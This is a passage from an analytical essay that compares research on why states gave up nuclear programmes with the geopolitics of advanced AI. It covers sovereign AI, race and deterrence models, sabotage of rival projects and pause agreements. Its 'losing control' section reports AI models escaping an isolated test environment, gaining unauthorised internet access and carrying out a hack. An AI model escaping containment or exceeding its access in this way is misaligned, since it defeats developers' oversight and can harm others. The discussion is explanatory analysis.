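It is unclear whether a nuclear bomb would have saved Gaddafi. ElBaradei estimated that Libya could have had one between 2006 and 2010, but only if it had kept its foreign suppliers and nobody had attacked its nuclear plants. A bomb might have deterred NATO's air campaign, but it would not have prevented the uprising and would have been of little use against rebels inside Libyan cities.

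### Did other governments learn from it?

North Korea has drawn a lesson from Libya more openly than any other state. In March 2011 its officials said Libya had made a mistake by giving up its weapons programmes. In January 2016 North Korea cited Gaddafi's fate to defend a nuclear test. In May 2018 a deputy foreign minister angrily rejected a suggestion by John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, that Libya should be the model for North Korea.

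These statements show how North Korea justifies its weapons, but not that Libya's experience changed its mind. By March 2011, North Korea had already tested two devices and revealed a new enrichment plant. Libya's experience could have affected North Korea's negotiating terms, since it now refuses to give up everything before receiving anything in return. But North Korea also insisted on a step-by-step exchange in 1994, long before Libya disarmed.

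Iran's record supports the claim even less. Its leaders also criticised Gaddafi in 2011 and praised their own decision to keep their programme. But in 2015, a year after Russia took Crimea, Iran accepted strict limits in return for sanctions relief. Unlike Libya, it kept its enrichment plants, but it had been defending its right to enrich since before Gaddafi fell.

Högklint treats statements like these as part of a pattern of failures that has led to more covert nuclear work and less interest in arms control. All of that may be happening, but in each case other causes would probably have been enough. The war in Ukraine has changed nuclear debates in Poland and Finland, but neither country ever gave up nuclear weapons, so they may have learned only that Russia is dangerous. The same caution applies to any government that now trusts Western promises less.

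The choice of cases is also selective. South Africa, Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up an arsenal or a programme, and nobody has invaded them since. Nuclear weapons do not fully protect a state either. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

Supporters of disarmament have a similar problem with evidence. *A theory of nuclear disarmament* compares the historical "lessons" that diplomats and campaigners cite with what it calls a hard case, in which a state would dismantle its whole arsenal even though powerful institutions depend on the weapons and the public has long heard that they are essential. The table simplifies its findings.

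| Case | Gave up a whole arsenal | Institutions depended on it | Public belief in deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Yes | Largely | Hardly, because the bombs were secret |
| Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Libya and others that stopped early | Partly, at most | Partly, at most | No |
| American and Russian reductions | No | Arguably, in part | No |

No case meets all three conditions. Ukraine held its weapons for less than five years and never fully controlled them, and Libya had none. Both cases are therefore poor guides to what would happen if North Korea disarmed.

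A real effect could still be hard to see. In the earlier example, a government that valued its programme at 60 accepted an offer of 10 a year because it thought the other side had only a 10 percent chance of abandoning the deal each year. If Libya's fate raised that estimate to 20 percent, the offer would be worth 50 instead of 100, and the government would refuse it. Outsiders would see only another failed negotiation. To know that Libya was the reason, we would need private records showing that officials cited Libya when they turned down an offer, and neither North Korea nor Iran has opened such records.

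Ukraine has the best reason to regret disarming, and the law by which it joined the NPT gives it grounds to leave, but it has not left. Its leaders could think the 1994 decision was wrong and still stay, because starting a weapons programme during a war with Russia would invite attacks on the programme and could end the supply of Western arms that Ukraine depends on.

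## Do explanations of nuclear decisions carry over to advanced AI?

Ukraine had missiles on its soil that only Moscow could launch. Many governments now have a similar but milder problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because their hospitals, companies and researchers use systems that a foreign government can switch off. Advanced AI here means systems that are at least as capable as today's best and can affect the balance of power between states. Training them requires compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. The United States controls 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

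The British think tank Chatham House reviewed national AI strategies and found that only the United States and China seek to dominate the frontier. Most other governments want "sovereign AI", roughly control over some of the computing power, data and models (the trained programs) they depend on. Nuclear history might help explain both why two powers compete for the lead and why dozens of others want their own systems.

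### Fear of a rival's lead

The security model applies most directly to the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. The United States treats technological leadership as essential to its national security and restricts China's supply of advanced chips. China's strategy also aims at security, but in a broader sense that includes the stability of its regime and control over data.

Threats explain much less about other countries. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. The list includes Paraguay and Papua New Guinea, neither of which has an obvious enemy racing towards advanced AI. By comparison, Bleek found only 31 countries that ever explored nuclear weapons. Cost explains part of the gap, since 40 percent of the countries in CNAS's index have just one project, which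 may be no more than a data centre.

Israel fits the security model well because it invests heavily in military robotics and autonomous warfare. South Korea fits it less well. It announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, but Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist justified such spending as a way to gain freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race. North Korea, the threat behind South Korea's nuclear debates, is not part of that argument.

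### Relying on an ally's models

A country can use an ally's AI instead of building its own, much as it can rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic said it could not reliably enforce the restriction, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). The government lifted the ban after several weeks, according to the think tank CEPA. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Washington deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

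Britain had a similar experience that autumn. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangers, but reversed the request within weeks (Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026)).

Lanoszka's work on troop withdrawals suggests that sudden, unannounced steps like these should make allies reconsider their dependence, and many politicians said they were doing so. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes calls from Britain, France, Finland and Germany for more domestic or European AI. But the shutdown seems to have confirmed an existing fear of losing access to foreign models. The European Commission had published its plan to triple data centre capacity on 3 June, before the shutdown, and CNAS finds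 that the number of government-backed models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year because of that fear.

The comparison with nuclear protection is weaker when it comes to what an ally gains by building its own weapons or models. South Korea's President Park could hope that even a small arsenal would deter North Korea, but a weak AI model may be little help against an attacker with a strong one. The models that governments have trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier, though they can still be useful. A Swiss canton, for example, has adapted one to translate confidential documents. Most national AI projects also leave the country dependent on the same supplier. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the underlying chips, models and cloud services remain largely American, even where the partner decides how to use them.

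*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, describes a possible bargain that closely resembles the American deals with nuclear allies. The United States would promise "assured access" to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. The bargain also faces a similar obstacle, because many governments doubt that such a promise would last. They may instead look for leverage, such as scarce minerals, cheap electricity or a large market. According to the memo, a country might be able to use this leverage only once before AI companies go elsewhere.

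### Firms, agencies and prestige

AI companies can play the same role as the scientists and officers in Sagan's domestic politics model. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026), they have helped define what governments mean by sovereignty and have learned to sell it to them as a service. Homi Bhabha similarly offered India a cheap bomb. Unlike Bhabha, these companies are often foreign, so a government that wants more autonomy may be buying it from a company that profits when the government keeps relying on it.

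Prestige also has a counterpart in AI. The same paper describes Canada's national compute strategy as a signal that the country belongs among the recognised players. CSET identifies technological sovereignty as France's main motive and soft power as Singapore's. France wants a "third way" between the American and Chinese systems, a position that resembles de Gaulle's. Singapore has built models that handle Southeast Asian languages better. The wish to serve regional languages has no nuclear equivalent, because nuclear weapons work the same way whatever language a country speaks.

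Most of this evidence comes from official strategies and speeches, which were often poor guides to states' motives in nuclear decisions. The models trained from scratch are stronger evidence, because governments accept worse performance to control them. These models support the conclusion of Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that countries mainly want to manage their dependence. For most countries, sovereign AI seems closer to Japan's wish for its own nuclear fuel plants than to the pursuit of a bomb.

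### What is the comparison good for?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language studies, then added others from their reference lists. A work had to focus on AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She sorted the 43 into four problem areas:

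- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to control it
- international security, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, such as an AI version of the IAEA
- domestic safety regulation, such as licensing, liability and incident reports

Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two technologies differ greatly. The comparison gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing the differences precisely. It helps them avoid policies that failed or would not work for AI. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously.

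Critics think the differences matter more. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, but argue that this is the only important similarity. A model that helps chemists find medicines can also help a terrorist find a nerve agent. Dozens of firms develop AI, and nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it for download. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little further. Klyman and Piliero would therefore limit what states do with AI more than what they build. The precedents they cite include the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet ships operate near each other.

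However, they overstate the contrast when they write that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use that AI lacks. They base this on the claim that enrichment to bomb grade and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. But reprocessing has a civilian use, and making reactor fuel takes a country most of the way to bomb-grade uranium, so the nuclear line is also blurred, though less than AI's.

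Hatz's argument is convincing for the uses she describes. Her review cannot show how often the comparison misleads, because it includes only works whose authors thought the comparison worth making. Carrying over an explanation of why governments change course also requires more similarity between AI and nuclear weapons than borrowing a concept or a warning does. If we want to predict that sanctions or a new leader will stop an AI programme because they stopped nuclear ones, AI must resemble nuclear weapons in whatever made sanctions or a new leader effective.

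### Civilian value and private companies

A state that gave up the bomb lost little of use in peacetime, and the NPT offered it help with reactors in return. Giving up advanced AI may mean losing medical research and economic growth as well as the military capability. In the first row of the earlier worked example, the government stopped once the chance of severe punishment reached 0.3. That threshold would rise to 0.6 if the programme also brought civilian benefits worth 15, whether or not the military part succeeded.

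AI's civilian value also weakens Solingen's finding. Exporters and bankers had little use for a bomb that might lose them foreign customers, but they have commercial reasons to want AI. Their fear of losing foreign supplies probably still applies, since most countries import their advanced chips. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, suggest that the leading states could share AI's benefits by letting other states use models remotely without holding a copy. The June 2026 shutdown gave those other states a reason to distrust that arrangement.

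Private ownership makes the research on leaders less useful for AI. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. President de Klerk could end South Africa's nuclear programme with an order to his own officials, but a president who wants to stop AI development has to regulate companies that have their own revenue and may have customers abroad. Levite's definition of reversal requires an officially approved programme, so it does not cover a company that abandons a project.

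But companies have less freedom than states to defy the law. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this could make cooperation on AI easier than nuclear arms control, though they warn that governments may take over development once they notice how far ahead companies are. The American government's brief ban supports their first point, because it made a leading company withdraw its best products within days. The nuclear finding that carries over is that domestic supporters and opponents shape the decision, though the supporters now include some of the world's richest companies.

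### What outsiders can see and count

Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent, and enrichment plants take years to build. But an AI company can improve its models without changing how its data centre looks from outside. This weakens the case for treaties that work by reassuring rivals. In the earlier example of two neighbours, if inspectors catch 50 percent of cheats in time, restraint makes sense as long as the risk of cheating is no higher than 60 percent. If they catch only 10 percent, that limit falls to about 45 percent, barely higher than with no inspections.

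Controlling physical inputs may still work. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so suppliers have more leverage over compute than over ideas. Hatz cites one study arguing that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they focused on chips. She also cites another, which objects that chips give off no radiation and that releasing a trained model spreads its abilities in a way that has no nuclear parallel. Running a copied model takes far less compute than training the original.

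Nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a first bomb. Governments have stopped unfinished nuclear programmes far more often than they have given up finished arsenals, but we can't apply that finding to AI without deciding when a state "has" advanced AI, and any line would be arbitrary. The concepts of latency and hedging carry over much better because they never depended on a nuclear test. A state that pauses AI development keeps its engineers and chips, so it could resume fairly quickly. It would resemble the capable states that, as Mattiacci and Jones found, both started and stopped nuclear programmes more often than others.

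A related difference is that once a state has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, another hundred warheads hardly change its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on reductions. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, see no obvious plateau of this kind for AI. If there is none, the leaders in AI would always have a reason to keep going.

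### Losing control of the system

Unlike nuclear weapons, which can explode by accident but do not pursue goals of their own, advanced AI might act against its developer's wishes, and a sufficiently capable system could be hard to stop. Smaller failures have already happened. According to CNAS, in July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, disclosed the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment, gaining unauthorised internet access and carrying out a hack.

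This possibility weakens the assumption that a state becomes safer by getting the technology first. It also gives a government a reason to stop even if nobody threatens it. Suppose that two rivals can each build a dangerous system. Building alone gains a state 25 and costs its rival 25, while if both build, these effects cancel out. Each system also adds a 10 percent chance of a disaster that costs both states 150, an expected loss of 15. With these invented figures, our state's results are:

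| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0 | −40 |
| **We build** | 10 | −30 |

Building is better for us whatever the rival does, and the rival faces the same choice, so both build and each ends up with −30, worse than if both had held back. If the chance of disaster rises to 20 percent, each builder's expected loss from its own system is 30, more than the 25 it gains, so stopping makes sense even if the rival continues. Between those levels, an agreement to stop is as valuable as a nuclear agreement between fearful neighbours, and requires the same confidence that the other side is complying.

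Governments may not see the danger this way. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accident risks from AI are more subtle and theoretical than the destruction of a city. According to Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, debates about sovereign AI have rarely dealt with large shared risks. The main foreign reaction to the June shutdown was alarm about American control. The nuclear finding that perceived threats drive decisions therefore still applies, but the relevant threat could come to include a state's own AI system.

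### Has a major power ever held back?

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for major powers that had agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. They found no clear example. Three treaties look like exceptions, but they reject each one:

- *The Biological Weapons Convention.* The major powers already had nuclear weapons, and germs could harm the side that used them. British analysts wrote at the time that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect". The convention had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it.
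- *The Outer Space Treaty of 1967.* It banned putting nuclear weapons in space but not developing them, and few officials thought such weapons would be of much military use.
- *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.* It limited the deployment of defences that did not yet work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

This test may be too easy to pass. If major powers agree by treaty to give up a weapon, we can always conclude afterwards that they did not value it much, just as analysts can always find a threat to explain why a state built the bomb. The British documents partly address this problem because analysts wrote them at the time. There are also few cases, so the finding shows that such restraint would be new, not that it is impossible.

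None of the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers has given up its arsenal. The states that gave up nuclear weapons or programmes were mostly weaker, and several did so because a stronger state pressed or protected them. No stronger state is in a position to press or protect the United States or China. The evidence on nuclear reversal therefore applies best to middle powers, most of which are not trying to lead in AI.

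Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a nonproliferation regime the only multilateral option with a strong precedent. A few leading states would keep the technology, agree on how to use it and deny it to other states, which would receive some of the benefits in return. This would reduce the number of developers, but the leading states could still race each other.

### Why the offer to share the bomb failed

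The United States once offered to give up its lead in nuclear technology. In March 1946 a group of advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and subjected violators to "immediate, swift, and sure punishment".

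The order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would first have to submit to a survey of its resources, while the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, their secrecy about their research and their secrecy about their uranium. Under the plan, they would have to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

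Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to spying and perhaps to a preventive attack. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Support in Washington was weak because many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Each of these obstacles was enough to defeat the plan, so we cannot tell from this one case which mattered most.

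A state that led in AI and offered to share control would face the same problem of who reveals what first. The problem could be worse for AI, because inspectors can count warheads without disarming them, whereas a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows how it works. On the other hand, a close AI race might make a bargain easier to reach than it was in 1946, when the Americans felt sure of their lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to accept stricter limits when they don't know who will win. But Hatz describes a model in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

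## What could lead a state to slow, stop or resume its pursuit of advanced AI?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of several other American AI companies supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

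A government that slows down also has to worry that a rival will continue. In the earlier inequality, pB − C − sL > H, a rival's threat of sabotage raises the expected punishment (sL), an offer to share technology raises the value of the alternative (H), and fear that the system might escape control lowers the value of finishing it (B). No government is known to have stopped for any of these reasons yet, so the evidence is mostly theoretical.

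### Threats of sabotage

Superintelligence would be AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let a rival build it alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to start. The paper's name for this situation is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear superpowers.

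A state could begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's AI project. Spies would find out what the rival was doing, and hackers or bribed insiders would then tamper with its training data or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the rival might not realise that anyone had interfered. If secret sabotage failed, the state could openly disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

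Hendrycks and colleagues think the defender would have little chance of preventing all this. Data centres above ground are vulnerable to missiles. Building them deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

MAIM is only loosely similar to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to strike a project before it has harmed anyone. Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer comparison, and Iraq responded by working in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, malware aimed at Iran's enrichment programme, but Iran later enriched uranium to much higher levels.

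They do not expect sabotage to hold back superintelligence forever. The standoff would buy time and give both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a government that can show its data centres only run consumer services is less likely to have them sabotaged. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and making clear in advance which actions would provoke which response.

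In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that mutual deterrence has an advantage over a race because it slows both sides instead of speeding them up. But they warn that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### Can rivals see what they are trying to deter?

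A state that threatens to sabotage only dangerous AI projects must be able to recognise them. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could do this reliably. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American policymakers said it surprised them.

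AI progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow, and it takes place in many companies at once. An agency that spies on those companies to learn how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. The rival cannot easily tell whether the spies came to monitor its work or to steal it.

Even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose a government assesses its rival once a year, and the rival is making such a bid in 5 years out of 100. The government detects 80 percent of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 100 years, it would detect four bids, miss one, and raise nine or ten false alarms. If it attacked after every alarm, about 70 percent of its attacks would be without cause.

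False alarms also weaken deterrence. With these figures, a state faces an 80 percent chance of attack if it makes a bid and a 10 percent chance if it holds back, so restraint makes it much safer. If false alarms raised the 10 percent to 60, holding back would make it only a little safer. Its leaders might then reason as South Africa's did in 1977, when they expected punishment whatever they decided about the bomb.

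Arnold still considers MAIM a useful starting point and wants governments to track more signs of progress and agree on clear thresholds for action. His objection seems weakest for a single enormous project, which satellites could spot during construction, and much stronger for a company that makes a breakthrough in a data centre it already runs for ordinary customers.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

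The leading state could instead offer its rival aid to hold back, but as with North Korea's oil, the rival has to worry that the aid will stop. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that partly avoids this problem. The lagging state agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leading state shares other discoveries with it. The NPT's offer of help with nuclear energy is a similar exchange.

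Sharing discoveries with a rival can work where money would not, because the rival keeps up well enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. A country that takes money and stops research falls further behind every year, until the leader no longer needs to fear it and can stop paying. Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

However, when the rewards for winning are high, they find that such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Let p be the chance that the country behind would win a race. Racing is worth 100p + 5 to that country, and the leader loses the same amount. The 5 comes from useful products the country behind develops along the way. The shared discoveries are worth 35 to the country behind, but the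 leader loses only 15 by sharing them because it can still use them.

| Chance that the country behind wins | Its gain from racing, and the leader's loss | Accepts the discoveries (worth 35)? | Leader offers them (cost 15)? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | Yes | No | Race |
| 20% | 25 | Yes | Yes | Bargain |
| 40% | 45 | No | Yes | Race |

A distant rival would accept the bargain, but the leader does not fear it enough to offer one. A close rival refuses because it thinks it can win. With these figures, the leader and its rival agree only if p is between 10 and 30 percent.

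Sharing discoveries can backfire if it narrows the gap. Suppose the discoveries raise the trailing country's chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent. Racing is now worth 40 to it, more than the 35 it gets for holding back, so it takes the discoveries and races. To prevent this, the leader has to share only discoveries that help little with the forbidden technology. This is difficult with reactors and probably harder with AI, since a better way of training a medical model may also help train a more dangerous one.

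Sharing information can also show two countries that their capabilities are closer than they thought. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may compete harder and take less care over safety if they discover that they are close.

Sharing technology to keep a rival satisfied would be difficult between the United States and China, because American chip restrictions do nearly the opposite. Such a bargain seems more realistic for countries that do not expect to lead in AI, many of which mainly want reliable access to someone else's models.

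### Could winning be as dangerous as losing?

A government may also stop because it decides that the finished system would endanger it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should reach this conclusion. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. It also assumes that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

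If both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The project is safe from attack only if the rival does not understand the stakes, does not know about the project, or expects to win the race itself. A rival that does not understand the stakes would contradict the assumption that governments understand superintelligence, and a rival is unlikely to miss a project this large. If the rival expects to win, the race is close, and the government that started it may well lose.

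A state that avoids war must still keep control of the system it builds. A system that could defeat a foreign superpower's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it improved so quickly that rivals couldn't keep up, and that such rapid improvement would also make it hardest to control.

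Even if a state kept control of its advanced AI, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman think democratic institutions would probably not survive this. A secret, hurried project would increase the danger by excluding the public.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and races only if it expects others to. The two neighbours in the earlier nuclear example faced the same dilemma, and inspections were enough to help them because neither wanted to cheat a neighbour it trusted.

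Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes the less hopeful assumption that each country would most like to advance while its rival pauses. The table shows our country's results, using Gan's illustrative figures.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **We pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **We advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this situation, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. Trust alone cannot get them to pause, because each would still want to advance even if it were certain its rival had paused.

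These figures include a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if only one country advances. If that chance were above 34 percent and nothing else changed, advancing alone would be worth less than 2.5, and a country that trusted its rival to pause would prefer to pause too. The countries in Gan's model would then face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous governments think an unopposed project would be and how much they value the power it might bring.

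Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern in a model of two companies that can change speed at any time and have no treaty. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, but racing at full speed makes sense for neither when the risk is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or hold back, and either outcome can last because each company responds to what it expects the other to do. The companies in the model care only about profit, which a disaster would end. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

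### What if the rival does not stop?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt as a strategy. They argue that armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking. Without a way to verify a treaty, each side would also continue for fear that the other was working in secret. They doubt that fear of losing control of AI would be enough to make states stop. Some Cold War politicians said they would rather be "dead than Red", and officials in an AI race might similarly accept a risk of catastrophe above 10 percent if the alternative was falling behind.

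Katzke and Futerman argue that inspectors could verify a ban on superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has succeeded. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because companies are trying to build more capable systems for ordinary customers, and the same data centre could train a commercial model one month and a far more dangerous one the next.

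The rival may not even be racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI as capable as people. If Chinese leaders took this recommendation as a sign of American intentions, they would have a reason to start a project they might otherwise have avoided.

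A secret Chinese AI project would look the same from outside as no project. If that justified an American race, it would justify racing against any capable country, whatever the evidence. It is a better reason to improve intelligence and inspections than to assume the worst.

### What a pause leaves in place

A pause in AI development can resemble nuclear hedging, because the government keeps its chips, model weights and researchers. The value of the pause to others depends on how long a restart would take and how soon they would notice. In these invented examples, restarting means getting back to the point where the programme threatens a rival:

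| Time needed to restart | Time others need to notice | Warning they get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 20 months |

A state that only tells its researchers to work on something else might be in the first row. To reach the last row, it would probably have to dismantle data centres or send its chips abroad, and it would then lose the civilian uses of AI as well. Governments will therefore be least reassured when other states adopt the kind of pause that is easiest to accept.

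The warning can also shrink the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's model, two countries stop improving their AI while one is six months ahead, but both keep adding chips, and computing power doubles every six months. If the country behind secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it could no longer learn from the leader's new discoveries. If it resumed after a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips.

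Suppose the leading country needs four months to notice that the other has broken the agreement and three more to restart its own work. It could respond in time if the violation came at the start of the pause or after one year, but not after two, even if both countries had complied until then.

Closer monitoring would help, but neither country will pay more for it than the agreement is worth. With Gan's figures, the two countries can sustain the pause for just under 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause, they can sustain it for 25.5 months. By comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040.

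Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a sound basis for planning. The more reliable point is that letting chips accumulate during a pause is like letting a country keep installing centrifuges during a nuclear freeze. The 2015 deal with Iran limited centrifuges as well as enriched uranium, and an AI agreement could likewise limit new chips.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies use new models internally for some time before releasing them. A company can then build a larger lead before its rival knows there is anything to respond to. Governments that want a pause would therefore have to inspect companies' unreleased models as well as the ones they sell.

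Resuming would not always mean that the agreement had failed, since many supporters of a pause want it to last only until safety research catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of what is safe and continues once safety research or its rival has caught up. But a government might also resume because a new political leader wants to win, because it suspects its rival of cheating, or because its companies are losing money. In any of these cases, it could claim to have judged the technology safe enough.

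### What do the policies of 2026 limit?

Governments can restrict the development of AI, its release to the public or its export. Only a limit on development would resemble a decision to slow or stop a nuclear programme. The main American and Chinese measures of 2026 mostly do not limit development.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| American restrictions on new models | In use | Release, and access from abroad |
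| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitments | None of the three directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Would limit development |
| China's AI export controls | Draft | Export |

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which companies show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licences. But a ban that same month made Anthropic withdraw its best models, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A company that cannot release a model may still use it internally to build the next one, so these restrictions could widen the gap between the models companies have and those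 outsiders can see.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December under the White House Accord, which they signed with Trump in September (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Auditors could eventually give governments some of the information that a pause would require, but the companies have not promised to slow down.

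The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes much further. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026), it would ban superintelligence and systems with certain traits the bill treats as precursors, and pause the development of advanced AI. Enacting it would be a clear decision to stop, but an American law could not stop development in China. The objection that a rival may not stop would therefore apply in full unless China agreed to something similar.

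China's draft export controls, published in October, cover 23 AI technologies. They would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, as AsiaOne (2026) reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public would be exempt. The draft contains no provision for China to develop less AI at home. Export controls are compatible with a race, since a country that wants to stay ahead has good reason to keep its best technology from others.

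### Has any state decided to forgo advanced AI?

No government is publicly known to have decided to forgo advanced AI. Most countries have no model near the frontier, but lacking the chips and money to build one is different from choosing not to, as Sweden did with the bomb despite having a capable nuclear industry. Many of these governments are also funding national AI projects, so they have accepted a smaller role in AI without giving it up.

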